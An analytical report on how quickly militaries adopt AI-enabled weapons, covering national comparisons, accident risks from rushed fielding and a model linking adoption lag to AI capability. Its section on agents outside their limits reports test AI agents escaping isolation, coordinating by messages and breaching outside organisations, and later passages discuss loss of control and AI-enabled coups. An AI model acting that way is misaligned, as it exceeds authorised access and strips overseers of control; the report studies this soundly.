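Chinese military writers describe more ordinary obstacles. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-linked journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. The articles' writers worried about scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who understand too little about AI. American officials make similar complaints about the Army's data, so these problems alone don't justify a longer estimate for China. A better reason is Ding's finding that China is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it, though that finding concerns civilian firms.

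### Russia and Ukraine at war

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), published by the Army War College in August, distinguishes three models of military AI adoption. In the Western model, officials test and document a system thoroughly before fielding it, and getting from concept to deployment typically takes five to ten years. In the Russian model, manufacturers field a rougher system and improve it in combat. The Chinese model combines Western technical depth with Russian speed through military-civil fusion, central standards and steady industrial policy. Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst, says he inferred the Chinese model from public indicators because he can't observe how Chinese institutions work.

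Ruzic's main example is the Lancet, a Russian drone that destroys itself on its target and costs $30,000 to $35,000. Russia builds it under sanctions, with smuggled Western components. When operators report that its range is too short or its warhead too weak, the manufacturer responds within weeks. He cites about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024 and a hit rate of 77.7%. The hit rate is a Russian claim, however, and counts based on published strikes probably miss many failures.

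Ruzic contrasts the five to ten years the West takes to bring a new system from concept to deployment with "adaptation cycles" of six to 18 months among its adversaries. But those cycles cover changes to existing systems. His own evidence shows that Western companies can also make such changes quickly, since German contractors send software updates to Ukraine in response to combat reports.

He treats Ukraine as a separate wartime system rather than a fourth model. Charities raise money for a unit's needs within days, and Brave1, a government programme, moves civilian technology into combat within weeks. He doubts that any country could copy this in peacetime, because Ukrainians accept the risks only to survive. The same argument applies to Russia's speed with the Lancet, though he uses that speed as evidence for a model other states could follow.

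The table separates regime type from war.

| | Peacetime | At war since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | United States: 11 years on average for large programmes that have delivered | Ukraine: weeks to bring civilian technology into combat |
| Authoritarian | Russia: nearly 11 years from the Su-57's first flight to its first delivery | Russia: weeks to modify the Lancet |

Adoption was fast in both wartime cases and slow in both peacetime cases, whatever the regime. But the wartime cases involved cheap drones, while the peacetime ones involved large, complicated machines. Russia's T-14 tank helps separate the effect of war from the effect of the type of weapon. Russia paraded the tank in 2015 and still hasn't used it in significant numbers in Ukraine, so years of war did little to speed the adoption of an expensive weapon. War seems to shorten the lag mainly for weapons that are cheap to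 make and expendable.

Neither type of regime has a lasting lead in the cheap category. Russian units flew drones guided by fibre-optic cable in large numbers before Ukrainian units, partly because senior Ukrainians at first thought them crude. That counts against the idea that authoritarian officers always suppress new ideas. Yet the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, discussing Russia's invasion, describes the same harmful practices as Talmadge, including promotion for loyalty and barriers between units. In July 2023 Major General Ivan Popov said in a leaked recording that his superiors had dismissed him for reporting his army's problems honestly.

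This problem may have affected drones less because a drone crew can use a better weapon on its own and tell the factory directly what went wrong. Coordinating drones with tanks, artillery and aircraft requires many commanders to share bad news with each other. An authoritarian state's handicap is therefore probably smaller for a weapon that one crew can use than for a new way of fighting.

### Whether AI could replace distrusted officers

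AI might let a leader check on units without relying on their commanders. Drones and vehicles that record every flight and breakdown would make it harder to fake training results. Probasco and colleagues found a PLA request for software that scores people by the risky websites they have registered on, although it was unclear whether it was meant to score soldiers. A leader who could see how a weapon performed in each brigade would learn about its faults sooner, shortening the wait before units could rely on it.

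AI might also reduce the disadvantages of centralised command. Talmadge argues that leaders who fear coups lose battles partly because every decision has to go through headquarters. Probasco and colleagues found a PLA request for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from more than 200 miles away. With enough systems like this, a leader could keep decisions in the capital and still act quickly. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI advice partly because its leaders don't trust their officers' judgement. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* also suggests that the leadership could use AI for command to get around disloyal officers.

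One obstacle is official doctrine. Lim searched PLA Daily, the commission's newspaper, for articles saying that a human commander must make the final decision when AI is involved, and counted 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. These counts can't show what officers privately think. Xi could change the official position, but units would then have to unlearn something they had read for years.

Bad data is a more serious obstacle. Lim points out that AI trained on readiness reports will learn any lies in them, while AI that recognises ships from sonar or satellite images won't have this problem. China could therefore adopt targeting software quickly and still get poor advice on which brigades are ready to fight. Officers might also learn to make the sensor data look good, for example by flying drones only in good weather. Central control depends on communication links that an enemy would try to jam,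 and a leader who bypasses his generals has to trust the engineers who run the software.

Honest reporting could decide which country gains more from AI. With the ambitious estimates for the earlier stages and six months for the final stage of doctrine, training and acceptance, the American programme would take about 44 months, including just over 12 for production. If China halved the production time, but its officers hid failures and the final stage still took 18 months, its programme would take about 50 months. If its final stage also fell to six months, China would finish in under 38 months.

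### Adjusting the estimate

The table adjusts the ten-year programme for a complicated weapon in peacetime, without the help of advanced AI. The figures, in years, are judgements based on the evidence above, and the ranges are wide because much of that evidence is indirect.

| Stage | United States | China | Russia | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and software | 4 | 3.2–4.4 | 4–6 | Low |
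| Production | 2 | 1–1.6 | 2–4 | Fairly high that China is faster; low for Russia |
| Testing | 2 | 1.4–2.4 | 1.4–2.4 | Low |
| Approval | 0.5 | 0.15–0.5 | 0.15–0.5 | Moderate |
| Doctrine, training and acceptance | 1.5 | 1.5–3 | 1.2–2.3 | Moderate that China is no faster; low on how much slower |
| Total | 10 | 7–12 | 9–15 | Low |

China's design range reflects its many AI companies, its short contracts, and its reliance on foreign chips. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for processors designed by Nvidia and AMD. Russia's range is longer because sanctions make advanced components hard to get. Russia's final stage might be shorter than China's because many of its officers have fought recently.

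Testing is the hardest stage to judge. Both governments could order shorter trials, but Chinese defence experts studied in earlier CSET research worried that the PLA's standards and testing were not rigorous enough. Any faults that weak trials missed would then make acceptance take longer.

These adjustments suit large weapons best. For a cheap drone in peacetime, production is a larger share of the lag, so China's advantage grows. For software used by headquarters staff, the quality of reporting matters a great deal and factories hardly at all. In a war for survival, an analyst should start from wartime cases such as Ukraine's and adjust only slightly for the type of regime. The Chinese estimate should also be updated as conditions change. Permanent commanders in most senior posts, and exercises in which units lose and report it, would be reasons to use the lower end of China's range for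 the final stage.

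## Accidents and loss of control from faster fielding

Fielding a weapon a month sooner makes accidents more likely only if people would have used that month to learn about it. If the finished weapon was sitting idle while an office waited for a signature, removing the wait makes it no more dangerous. But if testers were flying it in snow, or one battalion was trying it before the rest of the army got it, cutting the month means people will find its faults later, when more soldiers depend on it. Using AI to analyse trial data overnight adds little risk, but holding fewer trials because an office trusts the AI may add a great deal.

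### Parts that nobody tested together

The M16 rifle that American troops carried in Vietnam shows how a good weapon and usable ammunition can fail in combination. An early version did exceptionally well in its first trial against the Army's standard rifle, according to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968). But Du Pont couldn't mass-produce gunpowder to the specifications the rifle needed. Time's *Powder Pains* reported that another company supplied most of the ammunition from 1964, using a different powder. The military had used that type of powder since the Second World War. Bartocci, writing in *Small Arms Review*, says that nobody tested and qualified the rifle with the new ammunition before it reached Southeast Asia. He puts more blame on the decision not to chrome-plate the rifle's chamber.

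According to HistoryNet's review of *Misfire*, a history of the M16, 90% of the rifle's jams occurred because it failed to eject a spent case. The soldier then had to push the case out with a cleaning rod, if he had one. The Defense Department ordered changes to every M16, including about 135,000 in Vietnam. In October 1967, a House subcommittee found that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence" (quoted in *The AR-15 … the M-16*).

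Defense Media Network describes a 1967 survey of nearly 1,600 men armed with the rifle, in which 85% said it performed well. But the survey couldn't include men who had died after their rifles jammed.

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Hasty adoption of one of its features is a better explanation than rushed engineering, because Patriot had been in service for 19 years. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its automatic mode borrowed its logic from a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, it came to rely on the mode without preparing crews to supervise it.

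Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that on 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew fired at what it took for an Iraqi missile designed to destroy air defences, and hit a British Tornado. Commanders then ordered launchers to stay on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired. That precaution contributed to the next accident. When interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18. Hawley notes that two of Patriot's 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in that war hit friendly aircraft.

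AI-enabled forces will have many more such combinations, and their parts will change more often. If a drone unit relies on ten pieces of software, each in either its old or new version, there are 1,024 possible combinations, more than testers can try. AI could help them choose the combinations most likely to clash, but misunderstandings between people, such as over what a tired officer means by "ready", will be the hardest to predict.

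### Less time to notice a fault

Engineers knew that the B-29 bomber's engines were faulty but lacked time to fix them. According to *A case study in modernization* (Prichard, 2022), the Army Air Forces ordered the aircraft before anyone had designed and tested a prototype. HistoryNet reports that Wright, the engine's maker, had two years to do development that typically took five.

In January 1944, only 16 of the 97 B-29s built so far were serviceable, according to Ortensie's *"Battle of Kansas" and the Birth of the Superfortress*. An emergency effort that spring sent about 150 of the bombers to Asia in roughly a month. By May the B-29 had suffered 29 crashes, and investigators attributed 14 directly to the engines and their associated systems. They found faulty metal in the valves, and engineers blamed some of the poor material on pressure to meet delivery dates.

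HistoryNet counts 414 B-29s lost while bombing Japan, 147 of them to enemy fire. The other 267 were lost to engine fires, mechanical failures, take-off crashes and other mishaps. The engine did not cause all of these losses, since inexperienced crews were flying overloaded aircraft from hot, dusty runways.

The haste may still have been worthwhile. B-29s first bombed Japan in June 1944, 21 months after the prototype's first flight. If Wright had taken the usual five years, the bomber would probably have missed the war. This argument is much weaker for a peacetime programme, because no battles would be lost during an extra year of engine tests.

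Some faults appear only after a system has run for a long time. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that Patriot's software tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a break. A short trial would have missed the fault. Ding argues that accidents like this often begin with how the military buys and develops software, long before a crew makes any decision.

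How quickly a force fields a weapon also affects how much harm a fault does. Suppose a drone's guidance software strikes the wrong target once in 500 flights, and engineers need three weeks after the first mistake to find and fix the cause. If 20 drones each fly once a day, they make 420 flights in those weeks, and one more mistake is likely. If 2,000 drones are flying, they make 42,000 flights, and the force should expect 84 more mistakes. With the larger fleet, the first mistake comes within hours instead of weeks, but this helps little unless the engineers are equally quick or commanders stop the flights.

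### One model in every unit

The B-29's engines also had a fault that spread because one machine made many parts. The gears that slowed the propellers kept failing, and Wright tried several quick fixes. Eventually somebody measured the gears and found that an automated drill, which bored a dozen holes at once, was badly out of line. The problem went away after machinists took over the drilling.

An AI model copied to every unit can spread a mistake to all of them. Suppose a force flies 1,000 drones a day, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about ten drones fail on a typical day, and commanders can plan around that. If all 1,000 instead run the same model, and the weather or an enemy trick defeats that model on one day in 100, the average loss is still ten drones a day, but the force loses all 1,000 on that one day and none on the others.

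After 99 good days, crews would also be more prone to automation bias, or trusting the system too readily. The enemy would have a strong incentive to look for a trick that makes the system fail, and the same trick would work against every unit.

A force could run two different models, so that a single trick defeated only half its drones. But it would then have to test and approve both models and train troops to use them, which would lose some of the time AI had saved, and models trained on similar data might share the same weakness. With a single model, engineers can also send one correction to the whole fleet. A mixed fleet is therefore most useful where failures happen too suddenly for a correction to help, as in air defence.

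### AI agents outside their limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

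Both companies slowed down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training on 20 September, the company paused training and much other work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

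None of these incidents involved a weapon or a military operation. The agents that broke into other organisations were general-purpose systems taking hacking tests, and they could plan and use computers. A guidance module that only tracks vehicles can't do anything similar. The incidents also don't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published how many comparable runs went well.

They are more worrying for the AI agents that the Pentagon wants for planning campaigns, and for the commercial models already running on its classified networks. The companies that knew these models best wrongly thought they had contained them, and OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. Better models may not solve the problem. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of Astra, with some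 safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an older OpenAI model. The test conditions were deliberately artificial, but the results suggest that a military that tested last year's agent can't assume this year's will keep to its limits.

The pauses also show how accidents delay adoption. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for new AI models runs from the day of public release, so a shelved model never misses it, even though military users have to wait for the model.

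### What an accident does to the schedule

An accident can delay a weapon's adoption, because commanders may ground the fleet while engineers look for the fault. Accidents grounded the Navy's Fire Scout helicopters for months in 2020, after nearly a decade of work to get them into service. Such delays can use up some of the time saved by faster fielding.

Suppose a programme cuts six months of testing, which raises the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 30%. Such an accident would ground the weapon for 18 months, so the extra 25 percentage points of risk add 4.5 months of expected delay. The expected saving is therefore only 1.5 months.

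The cut saves no time once the risk rises by 33 percentage points, which is the six months saved divided by the 18-month grounding. The table shows how this break-even point changes with the length of the grounding.

| Length of grounding | Break-even rise in risk | Expected gain if risk rises by 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 67 points | 3.75 months |
| 18 months | 33 points | 1.5 months |
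| 36 months | 17 points | −3 months |

AI could change the result by finding the cause of an accident quickly. If it shortened the grounding from 18 months to nine, cutting the tests would look much more attractive. But engineers would still have to make and fit any new parts, and the public may not forgive an accident as soon as its cause is known.

The average also combines two very different outcomes. In 70% of cases the weapon enters service six months early and stays in service. In the other 30% it is grounded for 18 months, so units get a year less use from it than from a fully tested weapon that had no accident. A commander preparing for a war at an unknown date might reasonably prefer the slower programme even though its expected delay is longer.

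Accidents can delay other programmes too. If the same accident led officials to add two months of tests to each of three similar weapons, the extra delay would total six months. Multiplying that by the 25-point rise in risk gives an expected delay of 1.5 months, which cancels the original gain. The other teams might instead learn something from the accident that saves them time, so an analyst should check how past accidents affected similar programmes before adding this delay.

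Nobody knows the real probabilities for a new weapon, but an official can use the break-even figure without knowing them exactly. She can ask testers whether dropping the snow trials would raise the chance of a long grounding by more than a third, and most experienced testers could give a useful answer. The calculation covers only time, though, and a 5% chance of an accident that kills 200 people may be unacceptable no matter how quickly the fleet could fly again.

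### Rivals who take the same shortcuts

If a country cuts its tests to get ahead, its rival may do the same. Suppose two countries each drop the six months of testing in the example. Neither gets ahead, but the chance that at least one has a long grounding rises from about 10% to 51%. An accident may also hurt people in other countries.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a broader version of this argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation. He accepts that the United States has good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals, but argues that superiority is not the same as security. Superior weapons can deter attacks but not accidents. New technology also tends to spread quickly to countries that care less about safety, so American inventions can endanger Americans. He expects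 the US military to lose control of some of what it builds.

Danzig doubts that keeping people "in the loop" helps much, and the evidence on automation bias partly supports him. He wants the military to plan for accidents, design systems that recover from failure, and work with opponents on shared controls and ways of reporting incidents. He also thinks nobody can reliably estimate the risks, which is a fair objection to the probabilities above. But officials who shorten a test are implicitly relying on some estimate of them.

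Later writers apply the argument to AI. Foreign Affairs (2019) warned that even the perception of a race could lead every country to deploy unsafe systems. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, adds that any lead would be short-lived, because the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is good evidence against giving up safety for a brief lead in models, but weaker evidence about armed forces, since a country whose units adopt AI three years sooner could keep its advantage even if both countries had identical models. Abiri also argues that clear rules can speed up innovation. Clear standards for testing weapons might do the same, but his examples come from civilian industry.

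More capable AI poses dangers beyond a grounded fleet. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that racing for superintelligence risks being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of AI. A country that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, even if the fear was mistaken. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet set on such a race, so American haste could help start one.

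Opposing AI systems could also trigger each other. Foreign Policy (2018) compares this with the stock market, where trading programs have caused prices to collapse within minutes. Exchanges can stop trading when that happens, but no one can halt both sides of a battle. The comparison is strongest for systems that fire or launch cyberattacks without waiting for a person, which most weapons now in use don't do.

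### The cost of waiting

Slow fielding also kills people. Steckler writes that years of delay in sending mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan led to the deaths of hundreds of American soldiers and marines. The Dhahran attack supports the case for faster fielding as well as the case for testing. Engineers had already corrected Patriot's timing fault, but GAO's 1992 investigation found that the new software reached Dhahran the day after the missile hit, too late to save the 28 people killed.

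If the weapon in the example would save ten lives a month in a war and the accident would kill 30 people, cutting the tests is worthwhile in wartime. It gains an expected 1.5 months, which saves 15 lives, while the extra 25 percentage points of risk add 7.5 expected deaths. In peacetime the weapon saves nobody during those months, so cutting the tests only adds the 7.5 expected deaths. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about how likely a war is and how soon it might come.

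People who want faster fielding answer that slow adoption in peacetime makes war more likely, because an enemy may attack while the military is weak. This is a serious argument that can't be settled by calculation, but it depends on the enemy believing that the new weapons work. A fleet publicly grounded for 18 months may invite the attack it was meant to prevent. Rushed fielding has also left soldiers with equipment that didn't protect them, as when the US Army issued untested body armour in the early 2000s.

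An armed force can sometimes give a new weapon to a few units before testing is finished. For example, it could equip two battalions six months early, warn them that testing is unfinished, and hold back the rest until the trials end. If a war started, the units that needed the weapon most would have it. If the weapon failed, commanders would have to suspend its use in two battalions instead of the whole army. This works well for drones and software, but much less well for a missile-defence system that protects a whole city from its first day in service.

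## Making the lag depend on AI capability

The cautious and ambitious estimates for each stage differ mainly in how capable they assume the AI is. An AI that drafts test reports would shorten the ten-year programme far less than one that outperforms every engineer working on it, so it is better to make the adoption lag depend on the AI's capability. Capability here means what share of skilled human work the AI can do and how reliably.

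### The model

As in the earlier examples of Amdahl's law, divide each stage's duration by its speed-up factor, which now depends on the AI's capability c, and add up the results. If a stage would be shorter than its floor, use the floor instead:

L(c) = sum over the stages of max(floor, today's duration / speed-up at capability c)

L(c) is the adoption lag at capability c.

The table applies it to the ten-year programme at three capability levels. An "assistant" does pieces of work that staff check line by line. An "independent worker" finishes projects that would take a person weeks, with occasional supervision. "Superhuman" AI does nearly all desk work better than the best people and helps run factories and simulators. The speed-up factors (in brackets) and the floors are all invented. Durations are in years.

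| Stage | Today | Floor | Assistant | Independent worker | Superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and software | 4 | 0 | 2.67 (1.5) | 0.8 (5) | 0.08 (50) |
| Production | 2 | 0.5 | 1.82 (1.1) | 1.33 (1.5) | 0.5 (4) |
| Testing | 2 | 0.5 | 1.67 (1.2) | 1 (2) | 0.5 (5) |
| Approval | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 (1.2) | 0.25 (2) | 0.1 (5) |
| Doctrine, training and acceptance | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 (1.2) | 0.75 (2) | 0.5 (5) |
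| Total | 10 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 4.1 | 1.7 |

The floors change the result only for superhuman AI. The speed-up factors alone would cut testing to 0.4 years and the final stage to 0.3, so both are set to the half-year floor.

The assistant's speed-ups are close to the cautious estimates for each stage, and the independent worker's speed-ups are mostly close to the ambitious estimates. No evidence supports the superhuman column, because nobody has fielded a weapon with the help of such an AI.

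Using a single lag for all three will cause large errors. A planner who applies the lag for superhuman AI to an assistant will expect the weapon six years too early, and one who applies today's ten-year lag to superhuman AI will expect it more than eight years too late.

### The lag falls while the gap grows

The technology gap is how outdated equipment is when units receive it, measured in years of progress at the old pace. It equals the lag multiplied by the pace of technical progress. The paces in this table are also invented.

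| | Today | Assistant | Independent worker | Superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag (years) | 10 | 7.8 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Pace of progress (old pace = 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | 30 |
| Technology gap (years of old progress) | 10 | 12 | 21 | 50 |

Superhuman AI cuts the lag to a sixth of today's, but the gap still grows fivefold because progress is 30 times as fast. The gap shrinks only if the lag falls by a larger factor than the pace of progress rises. Keeping the gap at ten years of progress at today's pace would require units to get new weapons within four months, but the floors on the lag add up to 1.6 years.

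Capability may also rise while a programme is under way. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy models how quickly AI could go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. Its median estimate is about three years, less than half the assistant's lag.

Suppose the AI is an assistant for two years, an independent worker for the next two and superhuman after that, and the programme switches to each new AI immediately. Design then ends after 2.2 years and production after 3.5, and units are ready with the weapon after 4.9 years instead of 7.8. But the gap is 39 years of progress at the old pace, 26 of which are added in the last ten months. Assuming immediate switching is also optimistic, since ChatGPT took nearly seven months to get onto the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal.

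In this example, a programme that began two years later would finish only about three months after the first, with newer technology. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when companies should commit to AI systems, similarly concludes that waiting can be rational, because a fast-moving frontier makes AI more valuable but not necessarily the system a firm could lock itself into today. Small trials are worthwhile when the skills they build remain useful after the next model arrives. An army has a further reason not to wait, since it may have to fight in the meantime. It can reduce the drawbacks of committing early by buying hardware now and keeping the software replaceable.

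### Changing the inputs

The inputs are invented, so it matters which ones most affect the result. The next table changes one aspect of the superhuman case at a time.

| Change to the superhuman case | Lag (years) | Gap (years of old progress) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 50 |
| Every speed-up twice as large | 1.6 | 49 |
| No floors | 1.4 | 41 |
| Design only 10 times as fast | 2.0 | 60 |
| Higher, peacetime floors | 3.2 | 95 |
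| Testing, approval and the final stage no faster than with an assistant | 3.9 | 117 |
| Testing takes four years | 5.2 | 155 |

Doubling every speed-up would shorten the lag for superhuman AI by about two weeks, because the floors already account for most of it. For an assistant, the same change would halve the lag, from 7.8 years to 3.9. Disputes about how much AI speeds up engineers therefore matter a great deal for near-term forecasts but very little for forecasts about superhuman AI.

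The higher floors come from the earlier estimates for each stage of adopting a complicated weapon in peacetime: a year each for design and production, half a year for testing, two months for approval, and about half a year for the final stage. They nearly double the lag. The original floors fit a weapon that a company can build on a converted production line.

Ruzic argues that the United States has an institutional rather than a technological problem in adopting military AI. The row in which the last three stages barely speed up represents a view like his. If he is right, more capable AI might hardly speed up testing, approval and acceptance, at least until someone changed the institutions.

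Testing could even take longer as AI improves, because a weapon that does more needs more trials. If testing took just under three years instead of six months in the superhuman case, the lag would be as long as in the independent-worker case. Treating the AI that helps develop a weapon separately from the AI inside it avoids this problem. A force could use superhuman AI to design, build and test a drone that carries simple guidance software, which would keep the trials short.

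The lag estimate needs a separate term for accidents. In the earlier example, cutting six months of tests added an expected 4.5 months of grounding. That is 5% of the lag for the assistant but 22% of the lag for superhuman AI, so leaving accidents out distorts the estimate most when the forecast lag is shortest.

The assumption that superhuman AI would make progress 30 times as fast is as uncertain as any other input. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that AI progress will slow somewhat, partly because larger computing projects take longer to go from approval to a finished product. If superhuman AI made progress only ten times as fast, the gap would be 17 years.

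### Averages and errors that move together

Forecasters who don't know which AI will arrive often average each input separately and then combine the averages, which overstates the gap here because the AI that speeds up progress most also shortens the lag most. Suppose the three capability levels are equally likely. The average lag is 4.5 years and the average pace is 12.2, which multiply to a gap of 55 years, but the average of the three gaps is 28 years.

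The estimates for several stages can also be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that each of the independent worker's five stages is equally likely to take half as long as estimated or one and a half times as long. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the chance that all five stages run long, for a lag of 6.2 years, is 1 in 32. If they all have the same cause, the chance is 1 in 2. An AI that invents facts, for example, would slow down design reviews, test reports, legal files and commanders' acceptance. But shortening one stage can sometimes lengthen another, as when a shortened test leaves units with more faults to find.

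Davidson handled the same problem in his takeoff model by running it 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs, some of which he made rise and fall together. He thinks he probably overstated those links and so made extreme results too common. A military model could use the same method, and its author should report results with and without the links.

### A cheap army with equipment from the future

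Davidson's *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage* warns that the technology gap could enable a coup. If progress becomes 30 times faster and the military still takes three years to buy new technology, its equipment will be about 90 years out of date. The US military spends about $1 trillion a year, and Davidson thinks a group with technology 30 to 100 years more advanced might beat it with a hundredth of that, or $10 billion. The group could be a private company, or a faction inside the government that bypasses normal purchasing. Nobody else would take the opportunity, because only the military may lawfully buy such weapons and it is slow.

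One objection is that an AI able to make progress 30 times faster would also shorten Davidson's three-year lag. With the invented inputs, the lag falls to 1.7 years and the gap to 50 years, half the century he estimates. But with the higher peacetime floors, the lag is 3.2 years and the gap 95 years, very close to his estimate. His three-year lag is plausible for complicated hardware, even with very capable AI.

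A more damaging objection is that the plotters have an adoption lag of their own. They can skip testing and approval, but they still have to design weapons, make them and learn to use them. In the superhuman case, this takes them 1.1 years, compared with 1.7 for the military. Their lead is then 0.6 years, equivalent to 18 years of progress at the old rate, or 20 years with the higher floors. To be a century ahead of the army, they would need to field new technology almost as soon as it was invented.

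A lead of about 20 years would still be dangerous, since Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq technologically in 1991. But the coalition also had hundreds of thousands of troops, so the Gulf War doesn't show that 20 years of progress would let a small force beat one with a hundred times its budget. Davidson gives no calculation for that ratio. Progress would probably be uneven too. If AI research sped up 30-fold but engineers still had to test-fire rocket motors one at a time, missiles would improve much more slowly than software.

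A group building weapons would also have to keep its work secret, because it needs explosives, factories and people, and the government can seize the factories and arrest the people once it notices. Nuclear weapons would deter a foreign state that gained such a lead, as Weisiger argues, but they would be of little use against plotters in the government's own capital.

Davidson's argument is strongest for weapons that need no factory. Someone who used superhuman AI to break into military networks, or to take over drones that others had already built, would skip production and most training. Their lag could be weeks, and their lead over a military on a 1.7-year cycle could approach 50 years.

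He suggests three remedies. The military could automate its purchasing and integrate new AI much faster, governments could delay AI progress until purchasing is fast and safe, or governments could watch more closely for secret weapons projects. He admits that the call for speed will surprise people in AI safety, many of whom would rather delay military AI. In the model, once the military's lag is near its floors, more capable AI can do little to shorten it further, so faster purchasing would have to come from changing the rules or overlapping the stages, which carries some risk of accidents. Slower progress narrows the gap more reliably. With an independent worker and progress at five times the old pace, the gap is 21 years instead of 50. Closer monitoring wouldn't narrow it, but it would make the gap harder for a private group to exploit.

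### How existing models treat the lag

The best-known models of AI progress include little about adoption. Davidson's takeoff model formalises faster progress in AI software, chips and economic output. Sarma and colleagues cite it in support of faster adoption, but Davidson lists as a limitation that it assumes no delay between developing an AI and deploying it.

He does discuss the delay outside the calculation, and his reasoning resembles the formula above. He distinguishes the strictly necessary deployment lag from the actual one, expects longer lags for weaker AI than for stronger AI, and thinks better AI may push the actual lag towards the necessary one, which corresponds to the floor. His definition of a task that AI could "readily" do allows an organisation up to a year to adjust its work, if it makes that a priority. He doesn't expect large delays in AI research or chip-making, because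 those industries aren't customer-facing and so meet fewer regulations and less public distrust. Only part of that reasoning applies to weapons, which aren't customer-facing either but are heavily regulated.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment in AI affects the whole economy. In the model, the share of work that AI can do rises with effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The model includes frictions that slow the building of chips, data centres and other capital, and an optional setting lets uncertainty delay investment. Epoch AI says future versions may include regulations that stop AI from taking over certain jobs, such as a judge's. A military version would need such limits from the start.

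*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, an economic model from March 2026, lets AI capability grow exponentially while adoption follows an S-curve with its own speed and ceiling. Neither the speed nor the ceiling depends on how capable the AI is, so the model treats adoption as one fixed process. L(c), the lag as a function of capability, is meant to replace that assumption. The model could drop it by letting the adoption speed rise with capability.

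Even for AI of similar quality, adoption times differ widely by product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors. Weapons also need approval, integration and training, so an estimate for a weapon should start from the medical figures rather than the coding ones.

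Sarma and colleagues report a survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, only by 2116. That implies a lag of 69 years, down from 104 in the survey a year earlier. The two questions are worded differently, and changing the wording of even one such question can move answers by 10 to 15 years. Still, the implied lag fell by a third in a year, which is a reason not to treat it as fixed.

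Forecasts of when AI reaches each capability level don't estimate the lag either. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding, and its December 2025 version puts that milestone about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for being too sensitive to one input, which could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Because the dates are so uncertain, it is better to tie the lag to capability than to a calendar year. An estimate of the lag in 2032 would be wrong if AI arrived late, but an estimate of the lag for AI that can act as an independent worker would still be usable. Waiting for better AI is also risky, because it could be two decades away.

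### What should change each input

| Input | Evidence that should change it |
|---|---|
| Capability level | Whether AI agents finish projects lasting several weeks on work like a programme office's |
| Design speed-up | Time from contract to first successful trial, compared with similar weapons begun in the same year |
| Production floor | Time a new plant or converted line takes to deliver its first useful batch |
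| Testing speed-up | How many live trials officials require, and whether they reuse accredited simulators |
| Approval speed-up | Dates of requests and decisions, including time spent waiting for evidence |
| Final-stage speed-up | Time from delivery to routine use by ordinary units |
| Pace of progress | How quickly new weapons outclass old ones in trials or combat |
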